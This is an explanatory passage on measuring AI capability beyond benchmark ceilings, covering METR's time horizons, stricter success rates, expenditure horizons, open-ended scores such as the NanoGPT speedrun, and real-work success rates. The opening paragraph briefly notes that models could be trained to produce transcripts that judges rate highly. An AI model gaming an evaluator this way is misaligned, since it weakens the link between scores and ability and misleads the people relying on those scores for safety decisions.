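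A method that fails on new types of model is risky for safety decisions, because those models are the most likely to be far above the old ceiling. Pairwise judging seems useful for ranking similar models that have all solved the same items, and for deciding which to test further, but it isn't reliable enough to rule out a dangerous ability. If developers used it for decisions, they might train models to produce transcripts that judges rate highly, which would weaken the link between the transcript and the ability.

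### Other measures on the same or similar tasks

#### A stricter success rate

A tester can require several successes in a row. A system with a 97% chance of success on each run succeeds ten times in a row 74% of the time, and one with a 99% chance does so 90% of the time. The gap looks larger, but it comes from the same runs, so it adds no new information. To measure such high rates well, the tester has to run each task many more times.

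Under the Rasch model, a stricter success rate measures the same ability, because one number determines the chance of success on both easy and hard tasks. METR's results do not fit this assumption well, so the stricter rate that Marcus prefers partly measures reliability rather than ability.

Using a stricter success rate leaves extra room on METR's suite, but this may not last. According to Naam, METR's chart put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, which is two doublings short of 16 hours. If the 80% horizon also doubled every four months, models would use up that room in about eight months.

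#### Speed and cost

Two systems with perfect scores can still differ in how much time or computing power they need. These differences matter to customers, but they are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on harder tasks. A slower system may be checking its answers, which could help it on a difficult problem. Time also depends on the hardware and how many other customers are sharing it, so the number of steps or tokens is easier to compare.

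The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI system and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI system is the better choice, and above it people are.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, but considered this figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have achieved about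 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

A model's expenditure horizon depends partly on price, so it could rise if a company halved what it charges for the model, even if the model's ability stayed the same. It is still very useful for judging whether AI systems will speed up AI research, since a laboratory has to decide how to spend its budget.

#### Scores without a maximum

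The speedrun also shows the advantage of an open-ended score. Nobody knows the shortest possible training time, so no contestant can get full marks, and a better model can always try to beat the record. Program speed and profit from a simulated business are also open-ended scores.

An open-ended score can still be imprecise. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise. Progress also gets harder as the record improves, so a 1% gain in 2026 may represent more skill than a 1% gain in 2024. To compare models, testers should start them all from the same version with the same budget. Even then, the result measures skill at improving one system and may be a poor guide to performance on other work. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI systems' ideas could in principle be used, but many were not very original.

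#### Success on real work

A company can also record how often AI agents complete the tasks its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for its own research tasks, and these were far from any ceiling:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On the Rasch scale, these are gains of about 1.0 and 1.3 units in seven months. The actual improvement could be larger if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, or smaller if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid. The averages also cover very different activities. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

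This ability is broader than the one METR's software tasks measure. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people and other tasks, that its goals can change, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, since the tasks and the grading belong to the company.

#### Estimates from a general capability index

Analysts can also extrapolate a time horizon from other tests. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

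Such an estimate assumes that a relation analysts found among weaker models continues above the old ceiling. The lack of equal units that Lewis describes is a reason to doubt that assumption.

Naam compared estimates of this kind with company data on real work. By his calculation, agents completed 80% of tasks that took about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from the index were 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine and six hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four, probably because test tasks are more self-contained than ordinary research work.
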